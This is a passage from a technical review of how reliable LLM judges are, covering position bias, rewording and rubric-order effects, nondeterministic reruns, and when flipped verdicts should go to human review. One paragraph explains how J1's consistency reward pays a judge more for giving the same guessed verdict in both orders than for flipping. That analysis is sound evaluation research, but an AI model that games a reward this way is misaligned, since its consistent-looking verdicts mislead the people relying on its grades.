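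Most judges return a verdict instead of a probability, and two verdicts on one pair provide little evidence about the size of the bias. Many swapped pairs together provide more. On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues recovered the biases they had built into the judges.

Once a judge's bias is known, it can be used to correct verdicts from a single order, if the judge's probabilities are available. Suppose a judge has a bias of 2 in log-odds towards the second answer and gives A, shown first, a 27% chance of being better. That is a log-odds of −1. Removing the bias raises it to +1, or a 73% chance, which changes the verdict from B to A.

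This correction works only if the bias is constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's flips split almost evenly on MT-Bench, so a correction estimated there would be close to zero. On DevBench, it flipped on 24 of every 100 pairs, and 23 of those flips favoured the later answer. The MT-Bench correction would have left that bias in place. Shi and colleagues allowed ties on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, which may explain part of the difference. The safe course is to estimate the bias on the same kind of task, with the same instructions, as the verdicts that need correcting.

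When flips go equally often in both directions, the judge has no overall preference for the first or second answer to correct, so these are the pairs for which human review makes sense. Some of these flips are noise. Others may occur because order affects each pair differently. For example, reading a detailed answer first might make a short one look incomplete, while in another pair, reading the short answer first might make the detailed one look padded. Repeating each order several times can distinguish noise from order effects. If the judge keeps choosing A in one order and B in the other, the order is responsible. If its verdict varies within a single order, the judge is close to undecided.

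Two of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7, had similar flip rates on MT-Bench, 18.9% and 18.1%. In a separate set of runs, Qwen's rate of choosing the first answer was 19.2 percentage points away from 50%, while MiniMax's was 2.0 points away. Subtracting these distances from the flip rates would be misleading because they come from different runs. Qwen's flips call for a correction first, but a correction would do little for MiniMax's.

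Some evidence also suggests that certain items are difficult for many judges. Shi and colleagues found that most of their 15 judges showed position bias on the comparisons where the judges disagreed most. A flip on such an item is better evidence that the item itself is difficult than a flip that only one strongly biased judge makes.

Reviewing flips can still miss most of a bad judge's errors. In the image-editing audit, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with human preferences, first on all pairs in their original order and then only on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Accuracy rose for four of the five judges, including GPT-5.5, which went from 84.5% to 89.0%. Accuracy for qwen3.5-plus fell from 49.9% to 36.7%, and it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 31% of pairs. Averaged over both orders, a judge's verdicts on flipped pairs are 50% accurate,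 so qwen3.5-plus was right more often on pairs where its verdict flipped than on the pairs that a review of flips would skip.

### Training a judge not to flip

Developers can also train a judge not to flip its verdicts. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers in which they knew the better one. The judge saw every pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning before giving each verdict. It earned a point for each correct verdict in the basic version of the training, but in the consistency version it earned a point only if it was correct in both orders.

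Whitehouse and colleagues tested the results on about 12,700 pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. They also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so that order can't affect it, although it can give both answers the same score:

| Judge with 8 billion parameters | Right in both orders | Flipped or tied | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
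| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point for each correct verdict | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 58.8% |
| Point only if correct in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| Scores each answer alone | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |

(The share wrong in both orders is what remains after the first two columns. The last judge's accuracy counts a tie as half right.)

All three judges are about equally accurate. The consistency reward cut the flip rate by 8.1 points without improving accuracy. The share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it gets wrong in both rose by 3.3. If experts review every flip and are always right, 24.1% of the pairs remain wrong with the judge trained without the reward and 27.4% with the judge trained with it. For the judge that scores answers separately, reviewing the ties in the same way would leave 36.8% wrong.

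The design of the reward suggests a reason. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two answers is better. If it picks whichever comes first in both orders, it earns one of two possible points in the basic version and nothing in the consistency version. If it picks the same answer both times for an irrelevant reason, such as length, it has an even chance of earning everything in either version. On average, flipping and guessing consistently earn the same basic reward, but guessing consistently earns more in the consistency version, which penalises a stable error no more than a flip.

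The training would help a team that drops flipped pairs from its training data keep more data of the same quality. The share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 63% to 71%, and the judge's accuracy on those pairs stayed at about 62%. On JudgeBench, the flip rate fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%. The share of pairs wrong in both orders also fell, from 30.3% to 28.6%, but that is about six pairs out of 350, too few to show that the reward removes errors.

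A judge that rarely flips can still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge of the same size trained on the same pairs by another method, flipped on only 25.7% of the pairs in the larger test, less than either of the pairwise judges in the table. Its average accuracy was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. A team that switches to a judge trained for consistency therefore can't assume that swapping the answers will catch the same share of errors as before.

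## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

A judge that scores one answer at a time has no answer order to swap, but a researcher can still reword its instructions and run it again. However, the new wording may change the question. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) use two prompts as equivalents, one asking whether a response is understandable and the other whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Someone who has to work through a dense explanation might answer yes to the first and no to the second, so a judge that does the same has flipped its verdict without contradicting itself.

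### Keeping the meaning the same

Subasic and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each judging prompt, and people reviewed them. The prompts in each pair shared few words, but a program that measures similarity of meaning gave the pairs an average score of 0.93 out of 1. Three annotators rated how nearly the two prompts in each pair set the same task, and their ratings averaged 76 out of 100. These checks rule out gross changes of meaning, but with an average of 76, some pairs could still be like the one above.

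*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used very short prompts, which leave less room for a change of meaning. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. A program checked that the two prompts in each pair allow the same answers, that yes means the same thing in both, and that neither is a near copy of the other. Nobody rated whether the paired prompts mean the same thing, but the paper includes all twenty prompts, so readers can check.

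An earlier version of the benchmark had a prompt that asked whether a response contained factual errors, the reverse of what another prompt asked. A judge that understood both prompts had to answer yes to one and no to the other, and the researchers counted this as a disagreement. The flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggests a fault in the test, because judges of different ability are unlikely to be equally unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, which had other faults too.

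### Rewording compared with repetition

The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items with human labels, and 25 judges graded them. Each judge graded each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. The loss of agreement is the rate at which verdicts match when the wording is the same, minus the rate at which they match when the wording differs. If verdicts match on 99% of items with the same wording and on 80% with different wordings, the loss is 0.19.

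| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 0.034 |

Models from one developer may share the same weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by developer. With this grouping, the losses on the first two tasks were still clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest loss they consider important. The evidence for the other two tasks was too weak to tell whether the losses were larger than that.

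Let $p_k$ be the judge's probability of giving verdict $k$ under the first wording, and $q_k$ its probability under the second. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The average of the first two, minus the third, is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

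The loss is zero only if the wording has no effect on the judge's probabilities, but its size also depends on how randomly the judge answers. The earlier judge has log-odds of +0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under the other. Its loss is 0.06 at a temperature of 1 but 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1, although the wording has the same effect on the underlying log-odds.

A noisy judge can therefore show a small loss even when wording matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement between identical requests fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and between wordings from 79.2% to 56.0%, so the loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less stable. In the harness, a trigger based on rewording would flag 44% of the grades, but rerunning the identical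 request would flag 32%. For this reason, the averages in the table leave out any judge whose identical requests agreed less than 90% of the time on that task.

### Why grades change more than choices

For the median judge, rewording changed the coherence grade of 24% of the summaries. The range across judges was 11% to 44%.

Much of this comes from the five-point scale. A judge can become far less sure of a yes without changing it to a no, but a similar shift on a five-point scale may change the grade. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as high and the other grades as low, the loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about a third more than the loss on factual correctness. Most of the original changes were by a single grade. The small losses on the other tasks are therefore less reassuring, because verdicts with only two options can hide a judge's uncertainty.

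The instructions may add to the problem. All five coherence prompts define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent but leave the grades in between undefined, so a judge can move between 3 and 4 without contradicting the instructions. Grades on this task were also inaccurate. The best judge matched the experts' rounded average on 45% of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched it on 35%.

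A trigger that fires on every change of grade would therefore send experts many summaries for which the instructions don't settle which of the two grades is right. If the grade only decides whether an answer passes, it makes more sense to review only changes that cross the pass mark.

### Voting across five wordings

Subasic and colleagues gave each of five models five wordings of every judging prompt, on tasks from dialogue to summarisation. They measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Verdicts from five runs of an identical prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 over models and tasks, and elsewhere the researchers give a lower overall figure of 0.24.

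Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the judge checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence. It was 0.28 when the judge rated overall quality from 1 to 10. Among human annotators, rewording the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72 in earlier research cited by Subasic and colleagues.

The results for yes-or-no questions are hard to reconcile. The original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five votes in 94.7% of cases, yet the reported rate of identical verdicts was 32%. The study is better evidence about longer scales, where in 41% of cases no score received more than half of the five votes.

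Rewording also changed which model came out ahead. When a judge checked the correctness of answers to reading questions, the ranks of four models changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranks did not change in any comparison.

The remedy that Subasic and colleagues propose is to accept a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. They compared this with other rules on three datasets that have human ratings, using the correlation between the judge's scores and those ratings:

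| Rule | Upheld (text similarity) | Topical-Chat (dialogue) | LLM-Arena (chatbot answers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five wordings | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Majority score, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Majority score, average for other items | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The last two rules differ only in whether they include the items without a majority. On Topical-Chat, adding those items lowers the correlation from 0.62 to 0.51, which suggests the judge's scores are less useful on those items and that people should review them. On the other two datasets, the drop is too small to be sure of. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare their rule with five runs of a single wording, so some of the improvement may come from asking five times rather than from changing the wording.

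To save calls, they trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt and the answer whether the first score will match the majority. It caught 85% of the cases that needed more wordings and passed 69% of those that didn't. They estimate that this cuts the average from five calls per item to two, but this assumes that no item needs more wordings. On longer scales, the first score matched a majority in only 44% of cases. At that share, the same detection rates would give an average of about three calls.

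### Changing the form of the rubric

The order of a rubric's parts can affect the grade even when the wording stays the same. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that list five grades with a description of each. They arranged the grades in ten orders, with each grade appearing twice in each position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by experts, Gemma-3-27B chose the last grade in the list 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of these positions close to 20% of the time.

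When Xu and colleagues averaged the grades from all ten orders instead of using only the usual order, the top-rated answer changed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes. A single order gives whole-number grades, so two answers can tie for first place, and averaging can break the tie. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall bias, but its top-rated answer still changed on 21 to 38% of prompts.

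Averaging over orders brought the grades closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while running the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. In prompts that asked for several grades at once, changing a criterion's position also shifted its average grade by up to 0.8 points.

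In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the grading scale, changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and renumbering the other grades to match. Subtracting each new grade from 6 converts it back to the usual scale. They ran seven judges on five benchmarks and compared agreement after the reversal with agreement between two identical requests. Agreement was more than 0.02 lower after the reversal in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations.

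Comparing the results with those for identical requests changes which judges look reliable. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade after the reversal on 81% of items and GPT-5.4 on 82%. But Gemma repeated its grade on 98% of identical requests and GPT-5.4 on 86%. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

The test can't detect that a judge is ignoring the new definitions when its answer is the midpoint of the scale. A judge that keeps answering 4 appears to have changed its grade to 2, but one that keeps answering 3 appears consistent, because 6 − 3 is 3.

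Reversed numbering goes against convention, so a judge may flip its verdict only because it reverted to the usual scale. Such a flip is weak evidence that the answer is hard to grade. Before paying experts to review these flips, a team can keep the usual numbering or average the grades from both directions, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Averaging brought grades slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, but it requires a second call for every item.

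### Proving an error without a reference label

For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 rules for counsellors in support conversations, each with an affirmative and a negated version. For example, the affirmative version of one rule is that the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn, and the negated version is that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Two more versions of each rule add an exception, one as a condition at the start and the other as a separate sentence at the end. Each version is in both Korean and English. The judge decides whether the conversation met the rule, violated it or fell outside it.

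When a judge gives different verdicts on the same conversation under two equivalent versions of its instructions, at least one verdict is wrong, as in the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues. This holds even if the flip came from random variation between runs. Both verdicts can be wrong, because there are three possible verdicts. With Korean rules, verdicts under the affirmative and negated versions differed in 14.1% of cases, so at least 7% of all verdicts under those two versions were wrong. With English rules, they differed in 12.1% of cases.

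Han and Kim also built 144 short conversations that test the boundaries of the rules. The flip rates there cover both pairs of equivalent versions:

| Judge | Flips, Korean rules | Flips, English rules | Agreement between identical requests (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
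| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% | 0.74 |

Some of GPT-5.4 nano's flips must come from its variation between runs, but one of Claude Haiku 4.5's flips had another cause. The counsellor ended one conversation with a summary, and Haiku marked the rule as met under both English versions and the affirmative Korean one. Under the negated Korean version, it marked the rule as violated after writing that the counsellor had summarised the conversation. It had described the conversation correctly but misapplied the double negative. An expert who regraded the conversation would correct only that verdict, but wording the rule affirmatively could prevent the same mistake in other conversations.

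The proof depends on the two versions being exactly equivalent. The two versions of the summary rule are equivalent because every conversation has a final turn. Another rule requires the counsellor to ask about the client's situation before giving any advice, and its negated version forbids giving advice without having asked. If the counsellor asks several questions but never gives advice, a careful judge could mark the affirmative version as met, because the questions were asked, and the negated version as not applicable, because there was no advice to restrict. A flip on that conversation would not prove anything about the judge.

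Claude wrote all the rules and conversations for the boundary tests, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Anyone using such flips as proof of error should first look for cases where the two versions of the rule call for different verdicts, especially cases where the event the rule describes never happens.

### Verdicts that ignore the rubric

A judge that ignores the rubric will give the same verdict when the rubric's wording changes. Researchers can test for this by reversing the meaning of a rule and checking whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. A language model reversed one rule for each conversation, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected on only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2%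 of answers written by LLaMA.

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were negative. On Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the rule and its reverse as violated 82.4% of the time, and both as satisfied 0.8% of the time. Some of those double failures could be correct if the reversed rule is not the exact negation of the original. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors violates both "the answer recommends seeing a doctor" and "the answer advises against seeing a doctor". It would satisfy the exact negation, "the answer does not recommend seeing a doctor".

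A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the rule fixed. Bagaria and colleagues used pairs of answers, one written to satisfy the rule and the other to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. This judge often failed to apply the rule at all, so a steady verdict from it would be poor evidence that the verdict was correct. It is a small model from 2024, and the rates may be very different for current judges.

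Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rule alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. That doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because most answers may fail a demanding rule and pass an easy one.

Before relying on flips to choose items for review, a team can run both tests on a small sample. The verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes and reverse when the team replaces the rule with its exact negation. If the verdict stays the same in both tests, the judge isn't applying the rule, so a lack of flips is no reason to skip review.

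### Repairing the rubric

Sometimes a verdict flips because the rule is ambiguous. In Han and Kim's study, one exception applies when the client has asked for advice. Whether "I wish someone would tell me what to do" counts as asking depends on how literally the judge reads the rule. On 36 conversations with indirect statements like this, GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading in about 90% of its verdicts, while two Gemini models did so about half the time.

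An expert who grades one such conversation has to decide whether a hint counts as a request. That decision applies to every conversation with a hint, so it belongs in the rubric, ideally with an example. Otherwise the judge will keep flipping on similar items, and the next expert may decide differently. After changing the rule, the team should rerun the judge on everything the rule covers, including items that never flipped, because their verdicts may be based on the reading the expert rejected.

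A cluster of flips on one rule is a reason to inspect its wording, but the rule isn't necessarily ambiguous. Most of the flips on the Korean summary rule came from judges misapplying a clear double negative. A reviewer can check whether a rule is ambiguous or just misapplied by trying to defend both verdicts. If both are defensible, someone has to decide what the rule means. If only one is, simpler wording may be enough.

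*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle how the rubric should be interpreted before grading begins. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules for the evidence that the judge must cite, and the judge uses the same checklist for every answer. With GPT-4o grading student essays, agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and the method was also more stable when the rubric was reworded. Some of the improvement may come from a later step that adjusts the scores to match 200 essays graded by people, although Hong and colleagues conclude from further tests that this step doesn't explain all of it.

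With a fixed checklist, the judge repeats any misreading the list contains. If the language model's checklist says that a hint never counts as a request, the judge will apply that reading to every conversation, so its verdicts won't flip. The person responsible for the rubric therefore needs to check the list before the judge uses it.

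## Experiments that repeat the same request

A rerun keeps the wording and the order of the answers the same, so a different verdict must come from how the computer ran the model. One source is sampling, the partly random choice of each word. A lower temperature makes this choice less random. Developers can also set a seed, a starting number that makes the random picks repeatable. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the picks. If the model's probabilities for the next word shift between runs, the words can still change.

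### Variation at a temperature of zero

An AI judge's verdict often varies when the same request is repeated, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding). This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of its additions partly by the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. A different batch changes the last digits of the scores, which can reverse the ranking of the two most likely words if they are nearly tied.

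Someone who runs a model locally can keep the batch and the hardware the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation at temperature zero in judges run this way. On a hosted service, a request shares its batch with other customers' requests, and the load varies. Willison (2025) quotes an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that names this varying load as the main reason hosted models answer the same request differently.

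Moving a local model to another machine can make its answers vary again. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics chips. Accuracy varied substantially between settings with BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but hardly varied with the more precise FP32.

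Judges differ in how much of their variation comes from sampling rather than these other causes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, tested 11 judges at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs.

Reasoning before the verdict may magnify small differences between runs, because one changed word early on can lead the judge to a different argument. Yorke had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult requests at temperature zero, under eight sets of instructions. A rerun changed the outcome on 17.7 to 21.2% of requests under the four sets that asked for reasoning before the verdict, and on 2.0 to 7.0% under the four that asked for the verdict alone. Some of the verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as writing a reference answer, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.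 The verdict-only format was steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Without reasoning, the tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5% under the standard criteria, and Yorke had no reference labels to show which verdicts were better.

### Three runs of local judges

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three downloadable models as judges, with sampling on, and gave each judge the same prompts three times. It measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On MT-Bench, it used a version of alpha that treats a change from a win to a tie as a smaller disagreement than a change from one winner to the other.

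They also tested the judges on SummaC, where the task is to decide whether a summary is consistent with its source. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC | SummaC accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
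| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.507 | 0.628 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. If its runs split two to one on all the others, a single rerun would change about 26% of its verdicts. Three-way splits between A, B and a tie could raise that to 39% at most. These comparisons are difficult for people too. Qwen's verdicts agreed across runs only a little more than human graders agreed with each other, and the graders' alpha was 0.478.

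Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes the judges less accurate. The table is weak evidence for that, since each loss is no larger than the standard deviation between single runs (for Qwen, a loss of 0.2 points against a standard deviation of 0.32). A team that turns sampling off does clearly give up the majority vote, which added between 1.2 and 2.5 points.

### Fifty trials per question

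Three runs can't show much about any one item. Yagubyan ran 50 trials on each of 29 questions with two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 1. The measure was the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict. It ranged from 0% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini. (It can exceed half because the judges could also declare a tie. On one reasoning question, a tie was the most common verdict with only 44% of the trials.)

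Few questions had dissent rates near the averages of 13.3% and 13.9%. The medians were 4% and 6%. For each judge, at least eight questions had no dissenting trials, while another eight had dissent in more than 20% of trials.

Some of this variation is between requests that list the answers in different orders, because Yagubyan randomised the order across trials. A judge with no randomness that always picked the first answer would still favour each answer about half the time. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the average share to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the hosted service, but position bias may explain part of it if those trials also used random orders.

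Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of trials to see how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time. Averaged over easy and hard questions, reaching 90% took about three trials and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 questions where dissent averaged at least 10% across the two judges, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 were not enough for 95%. These rates measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, so a judge that consistently gave the same wrong verdict would match perfectly with one trial.

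The trial counts are rough guides at best because they come from only 29 questions and a single provider. Yagubyan also chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, which makes dissent more common than it would be in a typical set.

### The few items that waver

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari removed two of the obvious causes of flipped verdicts by fixing the judge's version and setting the temperature to zero. In an early test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite answered 80 requests, and each judge made every comparison ten times. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.9% of comparisons when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, and on 6.2 to 7.6% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

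The full study on the same benchmark had 5,000 comparisons, and Gemini's flip rate was 4.9%. All ten verdicts matched in 87.5% of the comparisons, so the flips all came from the other 12.5%. In those, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. Only about a quarter of them had a single run that differed from the other nine, so most were not close to unanimous. A team that ran each comparison only twice would flag about 5 in every 100, or 40% of those that ten runs would flag.

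Across the four judges and two sets of pairwise comparisons, flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's rate had been about twenty times higher in the early test, which used different answers and a different verdict format. A flip rate therefore depends on the whole setup, not just the model. The true rates may be higher than those measured, since Ayyagari didn't prevent caching, in which a service returns a stored reply to a repeated request. He suspects that batching and similar features of the hosted service cause the flips, but he couldn't test this from outside the service.

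Yorke found the same concentration and linked it to how strongly the judge preferred one answer. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders on a five-point scale, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get the outcome. A separate run measured the strength of the judge's preference. Rerunning the standard setup changed 43.4% of outcomes for pairs where that separate run showed no preference, and about 5% where it showed one of the two strongest levels of preference.

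Her overall figure for that setup, 21.2%, is much higher than Ayyagari's. The possible reasons she gives include her choice of two models of nearly equal strength, which made many pairs close, and her use of two judge calls for each outcome. Most of the changed outcomes went into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of pairs switched from one winner to the other. A team that sends every changed outcome to an expert would mostly be paying the expert to choose between a narrow win and a tie.

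The changes go in both directions, so they largely cancel out in a total. The overall score in Yorke's study moved by only about one point between runs. This variation may be small enough to ignore when comparing two models, but it remains a problem for anyone using individual verdicts as training labels.

### What extra runs add

Suppose a judge gives one of two verdicts, and picks the likelier one with probability $p$ on every independent run. After $n$ runs, the chance that at least one verdict differs from the others is

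$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Compare an item on which the judge leans strongly, with $p = 0.9$, and one on which it is nearly undecided, with $p = 0.6$:

| Runs in total | Disagreement appears, $p = 0.9$ | Majority is the likelier verdict, $p = 0.9$ | Disagreement appears, $p = 0.6$ | Majority is the likelier verdict, $p = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 18% | (can tie) | 48% | (can tie) |
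| 5 | 41% | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 11 | 69% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 75% |

The fifth run adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of seeing a disagreement on either item. The eleventh adds 3.5 points for the item at 0.9 but only 0.2 for the item at 0.6, because a disagreement on that item has almost certainly appeared by then.

Extra runs settle a verdict most reliably when the judge is already consistent, which is when they are least needed. Five votes are plenty for the 0.9 item, but on the 0.6 item a majority of eleven still backs the less likely verdict a quarter of the time. The judge's preferred verdict can also be wrong, however precisely it is estimated. The essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave similar grades on repeated runs, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, so averaging more runs only made the estimate of the wrong grade more precise.

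Extra runs are more useful for choosing what to review, provided the rule counts dissenting votes. If any disagreement sends an item to an expert, the 0.6 item is 2.7 times as likely to be sent as the 0.9 item after two runs, but only 1.5 times as likely after eleven. A rule that requires at least three dissenting votes out of eleven would send the 0.6 item 88% of the time and the 0.9 item 9% of the time. This separates the two items much better than two runs can, but it takes ten extra calls instead of one.

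With some judges, a single call can show which verdicts are likely to flip. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a rubric item. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, so the probability would have identified the unstable items without reruns.

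### A rerun or a swap

An order swap costs the same as one rerun, but it can be much more likely to produce a flip if the judge has position bias. Position might account for 1.5 of the judge's log-odds on the item where it picks A 90% of the time when A comes first. The judge would then pick A only 31% of the time after a swap, so the two verdicts would differ 65% of the time. One rerun in the original order would produce a different verdict 18% of the time, and ten reruns would produce at least one different verdict 69% of the time. At about $12 per 1,000 judgments, the price of GPT-6 as a judge, the swap adds $12 per 1,000 items and the ten reruns add $120. If the judge has no position bias, a swap and a single rerun are equally likely to produce a flip.

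A judge can be steady across reruns and still have a position bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha above 0.95 across reruns, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%.

Items that a rerun flags and a swap does not are harder to find, because a swap is also a fresh run and picks up the same random variation. They can occur when the original order works against the judge's preference. If a judge picks A 60% of the time when A comes first and 95% of the time when A comes second, a rerun in the first order produces a flip 48% of the time and a swap only 41%. This advantage is small. Better reasons to use reruns are that they show how much of a swap's flip rate is random and that they work on single-answer grades, which have no order to swap.

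For pairwise comparisons, then, swapping the order of the two answers is a better use of the second call than repeating the same request. A team that grades single answers has to use reruns, rewordings or the judge's probabilities. If it chooses reruns, it should set the temperature above zero, because at zero the judge can give the same verdict every time even when another verdict is almost as likely.

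## Whether flipped verdicts are wrong more often

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) can be used to test directly whether flipped verdicts are wrong more often, because its labels depend on correctness. Its pairs were built from existing datasets of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on them, but the best judges of 2026 are right on more than nine pairs in ten.

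Shaik and colleagues had four small open judges (three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B) assess 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders. Depending on the judge, 32 to 50% of the verdicts flipped. The verdict from the first order was right on 47 to 51% of the flipped pairs and on 60 to 69% of the others.

The first range is expected, because accuracy on flipped pairs has to average 50% over the two orders when the judge can't declare a tie. The second range is the main finding. The judges were wrong on 31 to 40% of the pairs where they gave the same verdict twice, so a flipped verdict was at most 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as a steady one.

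A trigger based on these flips would do little better than chance. Qwen3-4B flipped least, on 31.5% of pairs. By the formula for the share of errors caught, sending those pairs to experts would catch somewhere between 37 and 43% of its errors, and a random 31.5% of pairs would catch 31.5% of them. Qwen3-1.7B flipped on half the pairs, and reviewing them would catch 56 to 62% of its errors. (These are ranges because Shaik and colleagues give accuracy as a range over the four judges.)

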